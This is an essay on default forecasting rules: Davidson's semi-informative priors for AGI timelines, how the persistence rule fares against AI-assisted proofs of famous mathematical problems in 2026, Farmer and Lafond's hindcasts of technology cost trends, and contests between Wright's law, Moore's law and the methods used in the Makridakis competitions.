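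The 64 past years count as 159 ordinary ones, and the 16 future years count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, nearly double the 4.2% from counting calendar years. Both calculations use the same first-trial probability, start date and historical record.

Faster growth adds future attempts, which raise the estimate, but also past failures, which lower it. Under Laplace's rule the two effects almost cancel, since 16/81 and 40/200 are both about 20%. With a starting probability of 1/300, the past failures matter little, so the additional future attempts raise the estimate. This starting point is more sensible, but it makes the estimate depend on how a trial is defined, even after a long record.

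Repeating the calculations from 2026, after seventy years without AGI, gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years using calendar years and 5% using researcher-years, assuming growth continued at 11%. The persistence rule gives 12.5% for the same period.

Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to train an AI system. This takes more guesswork, because he has to decide how many doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research (he settles on about five) and guess how much the largest training run will cost in 2036. He gets a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if that run costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He then raises his central figure to 15% based on rough estimates of the computation done by a human brain and by evolution.

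| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These figures are all chances of AGI by 2036. To combine them, Davidson gives each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights because AGI had not arrived by 2020, which lowers the weight of any definition that implied early success was likely. The combined chance of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low-end assumptions give 1% and 5%, and his high-end assumptions give 18% and 35%.

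The adjustment can leave an optimist with a lower forecast than a more cautious person. Suppose someone puts 20% on AGI being impossible and the other 80% on a model with a first-trial probability of 1/10. After 64 years of failure, the weight on impossibility has risen to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. Someone who also put 20% on impossibility but started with a first-trial probability of 1/100 would end up at 6.3%.

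Part of the forecast period has now passed. Davidson calculated in 2021 that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. That figure leaves out AI progress since then, because the method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. The method also has no track record. Davidson suggests that future work check its calibration on the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important. Until someone does that, the 20% estimate for 2100 remains a careful but untested judgement about reference classes.

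### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong post explaining the report, thinks there is no clear-cut first trial, so it can't have a sensible probability. The commenter also thinks a constant chance of success per trial is wrong for any invention. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. It was barely possible in the eighteenth century, but by the later nineteenth there were dozens of working designs, and the first patent came about forty years before Edison's bulb. On this view, the chance of success is close to zero for a long time and then rises steeply once the prerequisites are in place.

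Another commenter replies that Edison found his filament by trying thousands of materials, each with about the same chance of working. The critic accepts this but points out that Edison's search was a short stretch at the end of a much longer effort.

Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to describe a distribution over total effort. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 50% chance that AGI takes at most 299 years of effort and a 25% chance that it takes at most 100. A forecaster can judge whether those odds are reasonable without picturing a first trial. Monthly trials would work equally well if the forecaster lowered the first-trial probability to keep the odds the same.

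I find this a good answer to the complaint about meaning, but the light bulb example raises a separate complaint about timing. Davidson addresses it with a model in which AGI requires several steps, completed in sequence. The chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After about fifty years, the estimates from this model and the simple one agree to within a factor of two, provided that both give AGI the same chance of arriving in the first hundred years and the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain. The last condition matters most. Someone in 1870 who knew about the existing bulbs would have had some idea how many steps remained, and so would have had little use for a prior.

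### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a pattern in the zeros of a certain function which, if it holds, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. The Riemann hypothesis was still unproved in 2026, 167 years later, so the persistence rule gave it a 1/168 chance, or 0.6%, of being proved within the next year. The record of notable conjectures that Davidson used gives almost the same chance, 1/170.

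On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof runs to 17 million lines. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it.

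The persistence rule treats 2026 as a year like 1870 or 1950, but 2026 was different, and there were signs of this beforehand. In August, Claude tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a new result on a related question. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's mathematicians showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, which settled another famous problem.

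Noticing that a process has changed doesn't produce a new forecast, however. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* covered the August result and judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Measuring persistence from the date of the change doesn't help much either. If the relevant record began with Claude's attempt in August, it was three months old in November, and the persistence rule gave an 80% chance of a proof within a year. It would have given the same chance for any other problem that Claude first tried that month, however hard.

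The proof is also weak evidence against the rule, because people chose the example after they knew the outcome. If there are 170 notable conjectures and each has a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year, one should be resolved every year on average. In hindsight, each of these will look like a failure of the rule, which gave it only a 0.6% chance. But 0.6% forecasts are discredited only if such events happen much more often than 0.6% of the time.

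### What a fair test would need

A list fixed in advance avoids part of this problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven prize problems in 2000, long before AI could attempt them (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). Six were still open at the start of 2026. Suppose we count each problem's age only from 2000. This overstates its chance of being resolved soon, since all six are older. On that assumption, each had a 1/27 chance of being resolved during 2026, and the chance that two or more would be resolved was about 2%. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were both resolved that year.

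This is better, though limited, evidence that something had changed. The list has only seven entries, and looking at it now is natural because two of them have just made headlines. The two proofs came within three months of each other and both depended on AI, so they are signs of a single change. The most famous problems in mathematics also attract effort that ordinary conjectures don't.

A larger list would help. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (6 October 2026 edition) ranks 500 problems by importance as judged by language models, and keeps solved problems at their original rank. A list that drops solved problems will always seem to show that nothing gets solved. If each problem had a 1/170 chance of being solved per year, we would expect about three solutions a year among the 500, and eight or more in about one year in a hundred. Eight solutions within twelve months would therefore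 be strong evidence that the old rate no longer applies.

Whoever runs the test would have to state the probabilities beforehand and decide what counts as solved. ProofAtlas lists 243 of the 500 problems as settled in special cases but not in full. The date of a solution also depends on the standard used. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says that the Clay institute awards a prize only after a solution has been published in a refereed journal or similar outlet and at least two more years have passed. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven problems to be solved, in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010. By the institute's standard, the Riemann hypothesis will remain open until at least late 2028, but if a computer-checked proof is enough, it was solved in November 2026.

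The list should also record when each problem was posed, so that the test can distinguish the persistence rule from a flat rate of 1/170 a year. The rule gives a problem posed twenty years ago a 1/21 chance of being solved in the next year, eight times the chance it gave the Riemann hypothesis. If AI solves old problems as readily as new ones, the rate of solution will not fall with a problem's age as the rule predicts.

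## Extending cost trends: the Farmer–Lafond hindcasts

Cost records allow a much larger test than theatre runs or mathematical conjectures, because every year in a record can start another forecast. Farmer and Lafond used such records to measure the errors from extending a trend. They chose a very simple rule, worked out how large its errors should be, and compared that with the errors in thousands of hindcasts.

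### The records and the rule

Most of the data come from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators assembled at the Santa Fe Institute by searching the literature for cost records. Farmer and Lafond added a few series and removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies. Of these, 43 are chemicals, and the rest are energy technologies, computer hardware, household goods, foods and DNA sequencing. The records span 8 to 79 years, with one figure per year.

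These technologies improve at very different speeds. DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84, so its cost fell by 57% in a typical year. Carbon black, a pigment, had a drift of −0.01, a fall of 1%. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile: a drift of −0.10 typically came with a volatility of about 0.10, and a drift of −0.50 with a volatility of about 0.40. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to expect this. They suggest that investors may have to accept more risk to get faster progress, or that fast progress may amplify fluctuations.

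The records are rough. Some give prices instead of costs, the milk series measures performance, and the figures for television sets are not adjusted for decades of improvements in quality. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would only make the forecasts more accurate.

The model behind their rule is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by the drift plus a permanent random shock. If a factory fire makes a component 5% more expensive this year and the drift stays the same, the forecast for every later year also rises by 5%. A best-fit line through the whole record implies instead that the cost will soon return to the line. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gives better forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

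To forecast a technology's cost, Farmer and Lafond average the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and extend that average, the estimated drift, forward from the latest cost. The intermediate costs cancel out of the average, so the forecast depends only on the first and last costs in the window, though the intermediate costs do affect the estimate of volatility. If a component's cost fell from 100 to 60 over five years, its estimated drift is −0.102 and its ten-year forecast is 60 × e^(−1.02), or 21.6, whatever it cost in between.

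Farmer and Lafond chose a short window of five years because many of the records have only 15 or 20 entries, and a short window leaves more years to forecast. They started from every possible year in each record and forecast every later year. The 53 technologies they tested, all of which had improved significantly over their full records, gave 8,212 possible forecasts. The main analysis uses the 6,391 forecasts for 20 years ahead or less.

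The 8,212 forecasts are much less evidence than they appear to be. The number of forecasts grows with the square of a record's length, so milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 2,701 of them. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast, and milk accounts for 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. Many forecasts also overlap. For example, one made in 1980 for 1990 and one made in 1981 for 1991 share nine years of shocks. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight makes no qualitative difference. To allow for the overlap, they simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same record lengths and ran the same hindcasts on them.

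### Where the errors come from

If the random-walk model is correct, a forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and their variances add up. With a volatility of K, the variance after τ years is K²τ. The forecaster also doesn't know the true drift. An estimate from m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, so it contributes K²τ²/m. The expected squared error is therefore:

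K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Error in the estimated drift and future random shocks contribute equally to the expected squared forecast error when the forecast horizon equals the length of the estimation window. With a five-year window, the drift error accounts for a sixth of the expected squared error one year ahead and 80% of it 20 years ahead. If the volatility is 0.05, the typical ten-year error is √30 × 0.05, or 0.27 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of about 1.3. If the drift were known exactly, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.2.

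The drift doesn't appear in the formula, so errors measured in units of volatility should follow the same distribution for transistors and for milk. This lets Farmer and Lafond pool 53 very different technologies in one test. They also have to estimate each technology's volatility from the same five changes, which doubles the expected squared error in these units and makes very large errors more common than under a normal distribution.

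### What the hindcasts found

The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. In their extended model, a fraction θ of each shock reappears a year later. A θ of 0.63 matches the observed errors and implies a correlation of about 0.45 between changes in consecutive years. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), autocorrelation multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) for long windows and horizons, which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63.

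The individual records show much less autocorrelation than that. Their average θ is about 0.25, and most of this could come from how costs are recorded, because many entries are yearly averages and taking yearly averages of a pure random walk creates an apparent θ of about 0.27. But simulations with a θ of 0.25 produced errors that were too small, and a statistical test rejected that value. The higher figure may therefore reflect other problems, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond say they can't tell whether their model is correctly specified, and they think θ probably differs between technologies.

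A single value of θ did, however, match the errors at 20 different horizons, which would have been impossible if the errors had grown much faster or more slowly than the formula predicts. The method's forecast ranges are best understood as a summary of how wrong such forecasts were for 53 technologies, with their shape taken from the model and their size from the data.

When Farmer and Lafond raised the window from 4 yearly changes to 8, 12 and 16, forecast errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts. For a 20-year forecast, going from 5 changes to 16 should reduce the typical error by a third. If drifts had shifted often, longer windows would have made forecasts worse, so the smaller errors are good evidence that cost trends are fairly steady. However, this evidence comes from the technologies with longer records, and fewer than a third of the 53 have enough data to test a window above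 16.

The hindcasts showed no detectable bias towards optimism or pessimism up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Few technologies have long records, so this finding is uncertain, but it is what one would expect if some trends flatten with time.

### When a trend beats no change

Farmer and Lafond did not score a no-change forecast, but their model shows when one would win. Someone who assumes no change faces the same shocks, with variance K²τ, and makes no mistake in estimating the drift because they don't estimate it. They do ignore a real drift of μ a year, which adds μ²τ² to the squared error. The comparison is:

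- Trend: K²τ + K²τ²/m
- No change: K²τ + μ²τ²

The shock term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison, and τ² cancels from what remains. The trend has the smaller expected error when μ² is greater than K²/m, or equivalently when the size of the drift divided by the volatility exceeds 1/√m. The horizon affects the gap between the two expected errors, but not which forecast is better.

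Extending a trend fitted to five yearly changes should beat a no-change forecast if the ratio of drift to volatility exceeds 0.45. The threshold falls to 0.25 with 16 changes and 0.17 with 33. Solar modules had a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, a ratio of 0.67, so five changes should be enough. Corn had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, a ratio of 0.12, so a forecaster would need more than 70 years of data for the trend to beat no change, and the record has only 34.

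The table applies the formulas to five technologies, using drifts and volatilities from their full records. The last two columns show the typical factor by which a ten-year forecast is off, assuming no autocorrelation, first for a trend fitted to five yearly changes and then for a forecast of no change.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Yearly changes needed for the trend to win | Typical miss, trend | Typical miss, no change |
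|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1 | 3.7 | 157 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | 0.22 | 3 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 17 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Corn | −0.02 | 0.17 | 73 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Autocorrelation makes the condition stricter, because a run of good years looks like drift. With a θ of 0.63 and a five-change window, the ratio has to exceed about 0.59 for long forecasts. Solar modules still meet the condition, but phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical with a ratio of 0.50, no longer does. One-year forecasts are an exception, with a threshold of only about 0.40, because some of last year's shock will carry over into next year.

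If a technology has no trend, extending a trend fitted to five changes triples the expected squared error of a ten-year forecast, which makes the typical error 1.7 times as large. With a 20-year window, the typical error is only 1.2 times as large. By contrast, assuming no change when there is a strong trend can be wrong by any amount, as transistors show. A forecaster with a long record who is unsure whether the trend is real should therefore lean towards extending it, provided that the drift is constant. If drifts can reverse, extending the trend can produce much larger errors than these.

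The forecaster can also extend only part of the trend. Under the same model, the best fraction of the estimated drift to use is r²m/(1 + r²m), where r is the ratio of drift to volatility and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. With five yearly changes, the fraction is 69% for solar modules and 6% for corn.

### The thirteen dropped technologies

The ratios in the table are known only in hindsight, and Farmer and Lafond also used hindsight to choose which technologies to test. They dropped 13 because their full records showed no significant fall in cost: nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, gas-fired power plants, onshore gas pipelines, Brazilian ethanol, corn, cane sugar, gas cookers, magnesium and three other chemicals. A forecaster in 1980 could not have made that selection, because it depends on later costs.

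The significance test is also closely related to the condition for beating no change. A technology passes the test if its ratio of drift to volatility, multiplied by the square root of the number of yearly changes in its record, exceeds about 1.3. A trend beats no change if the same ratio, multiplied by the square root of the window, exceeds 1. The 53 technologies that passed are therefore largely those on which trend extrapolation was bound to do well.

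The ratios for all 66 technologies give a rough idea of how much this matters. With a five-change window and no autocorrelation, 49 of the 53 retained technologies exceed the threshold of 0.45. Aluminium, primary aluminium and primary magnesium fall short, and electric cookers are too close to call from the published figures. Among the 13 dropped technologies, only nuclear power exceeds the threshold. Its cost was rising by about 14% a year, so extending the trend upwards would have been better than assuming no change. The significance test was only for falling costs, so nuclear power failed it despite its strong trend.

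Trend extrapolation therefore has the advantage on about 50 of the 66 technologies. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because chance makes some drifts in short records look larger than they are. The result depends heavily on the kind of technology. Trend extrapolation has the advantage for most chemicals and computer hardware. Among the ten energy technologies, it has the advantage for solar modules, concentrating solar, wind turbines, geothermal and nuclear power, while a no-change forecast has the advantage for the other five.

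The latest five yearly changes are too few for a forecaster to test which trends to extend. With so short a record, a technology with no trend would pass the test, in one direction or the other, 37% of the time, and solar modules, whose trend was real, would fail it about 30% of the time. Knowing what kind of technology it is helps more than a short record does, which brings us back to how the database was put together.

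Lafond and colleagues point out that the database comes from cost curves in earlier publications and is not a representative sample of products. Researchers seldom publish a curve for a product whose cost never moved, so the full set of 66 probably also overstates how often costs fall. Many of the chemical records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis. Hindcasts on those records don't test how the method handles a shock to the industry's main raw material.

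The selection affects the error formula less. Errors in units of volatility don't depend on the drift, so a technology without a trend should produce the same distribution of errors as one with a strong trend. Adding the 13 excluded technologies back might barely change the distribution. It might also make the errors worse, since keeping only technologies whose costs fell overall removes cases in which an early fall later reversed. Farmer and Lafond found that their results held when they discarded half the technologies at random, but they drew those halves from the 53 they had kept. The slower-than-forecast progress at long horizons is also more telling because it appeared in a sample that favoured improvement.

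No published study appears to have scored all 66 technologies or tested trend extrapolation against a no-change forecast on these data. Lafond and colleagues started from the same 53 and dropped two more, one because it lacked production data and one because its production had not grown. Nagy and colleagues tested their six formulas against each other. Baumgärtner's *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (2025) reviews this research and describes comparisons between Moore's law, Wright's law and more complicated formulas, but none with a no-change forecast. The missing test would take little work, as the data and the rule are both public.

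A better sample would take longer to build, because researchers would have to choose technologies before knowing how their costs turned out. The Oxford Martin School is planning a programme to collect data on how energy technologies and AI change over time. Whether the data make a fairer test possible will depend on how many disappointing technologies the programme includes.

### Solar modules, 2013 to 2025

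Farmer and Lafond also made a real forecast of the cost of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They fitted the trend to all 33 yearly changes available, which gave the drift of −0.10 and volatility of 0.15 used above, and set θ to 0.63. For 2025, twelve years ahead, their formulas give a median of 0.82 × e^(−1.2), or about $0.25 in 2013 dollars. The standard deviation is 0.82 in natural logarithms, so the 95% range, two standard deviations either way, runs from about $0.05 to $1.27.

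The range is wide, partly because solar prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimate of volatility. The forecast gave about a 7% chance that modules would cost more in 2025 than in 2013. Farmer and Lafond themselves gave about a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Checking the outcome means using prices from different sources. The original series records average selling prices that consulting firms collected. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) extends that series to 2024 with benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. For 2025, the International Renewable Energy Agency's annual report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), gives the same kind of European price for several types of module, but no overall average. Bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides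 and had 68% of the market in 2025, cost $0.27 per watt. High-efficiency modules cost $0.15 and the cheapest category about $0.07.

These prices are in 2025 dollars. The general US price level rose roughly 36% between 2013 and 2025, so dividing by 1.36 converts them to 2013 dollars. The table compares them with the trend forecast of $0.25 and the no-change forecast of $0.82. The errors are logarithmic and positive where the forecast was too high.

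| Module type | 2025 price in 2025 dollars | In 2013 dollars | Error of the trend | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bifacial | $0.27 | $0.20 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| High-efficiency | $0.15 | $0.11 | 0.81 | 2.01 |
| Low-cost | about $0.07 | $0.05 | 1.57 | 2.77 |

The trend forecast was too high by a factor of 1.2 for bifacial modules and 2.2 for high-efficiency ones, while the no-change forecast was too high by factors of 4.1 and 7.4. Both forecasts missed in the same direction, so the trend forecast's error, in natural logs, is smaller by 1.2 for every type, which equals twelve years of drift. All three prices fall inside the 95% range, although the price of low-cost modules is at its edge.

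Prices fell faster than the trend implied. A fall from $0.82 to $0.20 in twelve years is about 11% a year, and a fall to $0.11 is about 15%. Some of the extra decline may be temporary. Dardour and colleagues attribute the 2025 lows to oversupply, excess stock and a price war among manufacturers, and report that the Chinese government has stepped in to limit production. Prices below the cost of production are weak evidence of technological progress, and a forecast checked against prices during a glut will look too pessimistic.

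The trend forecast was closer than the no-change forecast, and the glut doesn't alter that. The no-change forecast would have been closer only if modules had cost more than $0.61 in 2025 dollars, over twice the price of the most expensive type above. But this is one forecast for one technology, and solar was already famous for falling costs when Farmer and Lafond chose it as their example. In the same exercise for corn, starting from 2013, the no-change forecast would probably have been closer.

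## Contests between forecasting rules

Running several rules on the same records and scoring them the same way is more informative than one forecast for solar modules, which can't show which rule to prefer in general. Researchers have made such comparisons for technology costs and, on a far larger scale, for business and economic data.

### Six formulas for falling costs

Nagy and colleagues compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on the date. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units made so far) doubles. Theodore Wright published the law in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that firms learn by doing.

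| Formula | What the cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best |
| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production one year earlier | Close to Wright's law |
| Moore's law | Date | Close behind, with a wider gap at long horizons |
| Goddard's law | Production in the current year | Worst at short horizons |
| Wright's and Goddard's laws combined | Cumulative and current production | Worst at long horizons |
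| Wright's and Moore's laws combined | Cumulative production and date | Removed for erratic forecasts |

The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but made large, inconsistent errors on later years, the usual sign of overfitting. The differences among the other rules were small. Even at long horizons, the gap between Moore's law and Wright's only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

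The errors of all the formulas grew at about the same pace. Nagy and colleagues used the square root of the logarithmic error because it rises linearly with the forecast horizon, and found an increase of about 0.025 a year. The error itself grows much faster than the 2.5% a year they describe. If the square root starts at 0.17, for example, the error in base-10 logarithms is 0.04 after one year, 0.18 after ten and 0.45 after twenty, so the forecast is off by factors of 1.1, 1.5 and 2.8.

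Forecast accuracy depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the formula. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A no-change forecast might well have been the most accurate for cane sugar and aluminium.

### Why time and production give the same forecast

Devendra Sahal explained the near tie in 1979, long before anyone had measured it. If the logarithm of cost changes by μ every year and the logarithm of cumulative production grows by r every year, plotting the first against the second gives a straight line with slope μ/r, which is Wright's law. Extrapolating cost over time then gives the same forecast as extrapolating it over cumulative production. In the solar record that Lafond and colleagues use, which is longer than Farmer and Lafond's, μ is −0.121 and r is 0.318, so cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years and the cost falls by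 23% with each doubling.

This works only if cumulative production grows steadily. It usually does, because it is a running total, and a factory that halves its output this year still adds to it. Lafond and colleagues derive a formula for how much the summing smooths out fluctuations. If yearly production grows by 10% on average with a volatility of 10%, cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2%. Even for magnesium, whose yearly production had a volatility of 0.63, the volatility of cumulative production was 0.21.

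Lafond and colleagues tested Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 products, using Farmer and Lafond's hindcasting method. Wright's law did only slightly better. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount.

This near tie overstates how well Wright's law would forecast in practice, because the hindcasts used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. For solar modules, someone who expected cumulative production to keep growing by 0.32 a year, when it actually grew by 0.20, would predict a cost too low by a factor of 1.6 after ten years.

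Knowing future production helps only slightly because the same random shocks affect both Moore's law and Wright's law forecasts. It can reduce only the error in the estimated trend, and only if production has grown unevenly, which makes the effect of production easier to measure. Lafond and colleagues' formula implies that solar production has grown unevenly enough for this knowledge to cut the expected squared error of a ten-year forecast by about a tenth. They conclude that Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate when production is growing as usual.

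### Forecasting by doublings

Some contests have been less close. Lafond and colleagues report that a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth found Wright's law vastly superior to a time trend. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (2007), an earlier version of the study, describes the data and the tests of Wright's law, which covered 12 technologies. Each forecast started from as few as two data points and predicted the cost after one to six more doublings of cumulative production. One doubling typically took two to six years.

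The choice of technologies probably explains much of the disagreement. Alberth wanted technologies that were still growing, and most had enough data for at least three doublings. Laser diodes went through 13 doublings in 12 years, and their growth was the most uneven of any product in Lafond and colleagues' data. Under these conditions, production should be a better predictor than time. With only 12 technologies, a few such cases can decide the result. Alberth also warns that all 12 had some success, so they may not represent technologies in general.

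The earlier version also found that Wright's law forecasts were unbiased on a logarithmic scale but too low on average in money. If the forecast is $10 and the actual cost is equally likely to be $5 or $20, the logarithmic errors cancel, but the average cost is $12.50. The same bias affects any forecast made by extending a line on a logarithmic scale, so a government that budgets for a hundred projects this way should expect to overspend.

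The other finding concerns the total subsidy a new technology needs before it can compete. For Brazilian ethanol, forecasts of that total were wrong by more than a factor of ten until producers had received about 70% of it. A small error in the slope of the cost curve greatly changes the point at which it crosses the price of petrol.

### Steps instead of smooth curves

Moore's law and Wright's law both assume fairly smooth progress. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposes a model called Step And Wait, in which a technology's performance stays flat for a time and then jumps. The length of the wait and the size of the jump depend on when the technology appeared, how many others compete with it, and its previous jumps.

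Sood and colleagues tested the Step And Wait model against eight others on 25 technologies in six markets, using a total of 804 years of data. These included exponential growth, which covers both Moore's law and Kryder's law (the equivalent for disk storage), and three S-shaped curves. Step And Wait predicted better than traditional methods such as the S-shaped curves. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law held for every technology even within a single market. They also found that newer technologies improve faster, and that improvements become smaller and rarer as the number of competitors grows.

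Step And Wait needs facts about the market, so it is not a default forecast in the sense used here. But the stepped pattern can mislead anyone who fits a trend to a short record. If jumps come at random, once every four years on average, 29% of five-year records contain no jump. A forecaster with one of those records would see no trend and predict no change, even though the technology's average rate of improvement is the same as before.

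Sood and colleagues also complain that people use Moore's law too loosely for a test to refute it. Supporters have cited both doubling every year and doubling every 18 months as Moore's law, but over ten years the first multiplies performance by about 1,000 and the second by about 100.

### Does production cause the cost to fall?

The two laws make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the rate of production. Suppose that, because of a subsidy, the world has made twice as many solar modules by 2035 as it otherwise would have. With the solar figures above, Wright's law predicts that modules will be 23% cheaper than without the subsidy. Moore's law predicts no difference, so a government could wait for prices to fall. The contests can't show which prediction is right, because they rely on records in which production grew steadily.

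The economist William Nordhaus argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2009) that such records make learning look more powerful than it is, because people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose learning has no effect, and cost falls by 1% a year for reasons unconnected with production. Demand grows by 4% a year on its own and by another 1% because of the lower price, so production grows by 5% a year. A researcher who attributed the fall in cost to learning would take the ratio of the two rates, 0.2, and conclude that each doubling of production cuts cost by 13%, when the true figure is zero. If the true figure were 16%, the same method would give 24%.

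Adding a time trend to the calculation is meant to account for progress unconnected with production, but the calculation can't separate the effects of production and time if they rise together. Nordhaus estimated the strength of learning in 34 American industries with and without a time trend. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.009, and without the trend only four of the 34 fell in the range he considers plausible.

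The error can distort policy because energy models are used to choose between technologies partly by how much each one's cost is expected to fall with production. If a model assumes a learning coefficient of 0.2 (a 13% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production) for a technology whose progress has nothing to do with production, Nordhaus calculates that it will underestimate the cost of producing another unit by 39% to 51% at a 5% discount rate, and so will favour the wrong technology.

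Separating the two causes requires a case in which production was not determined by price and did not simply grow with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. Battlefield needs determined how many weapons the government ordered, and output rose and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month by September, and dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car fell throughout.

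Researchers assembled three datasets to estimate how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with the passage of time.

| Data | Size | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle | 152 monthly series | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of military products | 523 products, each at two dates | 4% | 60% |
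| Contract prices | 7 categories of purchase | 7% | 54% |

The final version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. This is the best evidence that a subsidy can make a technology cheaper, but it also suggests that simple experience curves overstate the effect. Leaving out the passage of time raises the estimated fall per doubling of experience from 14% to 16% for labour and from 4% to 7% for unit costs.

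The contract-price result is fragile. The effect of experience disappeared when Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer allowed each category of purchase its own time trend, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original estimate. Their figures also depend on guesses about factories' prewar output, but they found that no plausible guess raised the share due to time above about 70%.

It is harder to know how far the results apply in peacetime. Labour per unit fell by about 2% a month for reasons other than experience, which is faster than costs fell for all but a few of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied. Some of that decline probably came from new machinery, whose effect the data don't separate from other progress. Wartime factories also made large numbers of each design with few changes, whereas solar modules have gone through many designs.

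Other evidence weakens the case that production drives improvement. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, compared how quickly 18 products, including cars, refrigerators and personal computers, spread in the United States with how quickly their underlying technologies improved. Products based on faster-improving technologies spread faster, which is the reverse causation that worries Nordhaus. Improvement also did not slow when adoption did, although it should have if production were driving it. However, the share of households that own a product is not the same as cumulative production, because people replace old products and many technologies are also used elsewhere.

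### The Makridakis competitions

Contests on technology costs are small, and none of those above reports how a no-change forecast ranked against Moore's and Wright's laws. The M competitions, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, routinely include a no-change forecast. Competitors receive the early part of each series and forecast the rest. The first competition, in 1982, used 1,001 mostly business and economic series and found that complicated methods were not generally more accurate than simple ones.

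The competitions test two ways of extending a trend. Holt's method estimates the current level and slope of a series, giving more weight to recent data, and extends the slope as a straight line. The damped version, which Gardner and McKenzie introduced in 1985, starts with the same slope but shrinks it at each step, so the forecast flattens. The scores below come from Makridakis and Hibon's *The M3-Competition* (2000) and *The M4 Competition* (2020) by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos. They are average errors, with each error expressed as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value, so lower is better.

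| Method | M3: 3,003 series | M4: 100,000 series | M4: the 23,000 yearly series |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, adjusted for the seasons | 15.5 | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| Straight trend (Holt) | 14.6 | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Damped trend | 13.6 | 12.7 | 15.2 |
| Theta | 13.0 | 12.3 | 14.6 |

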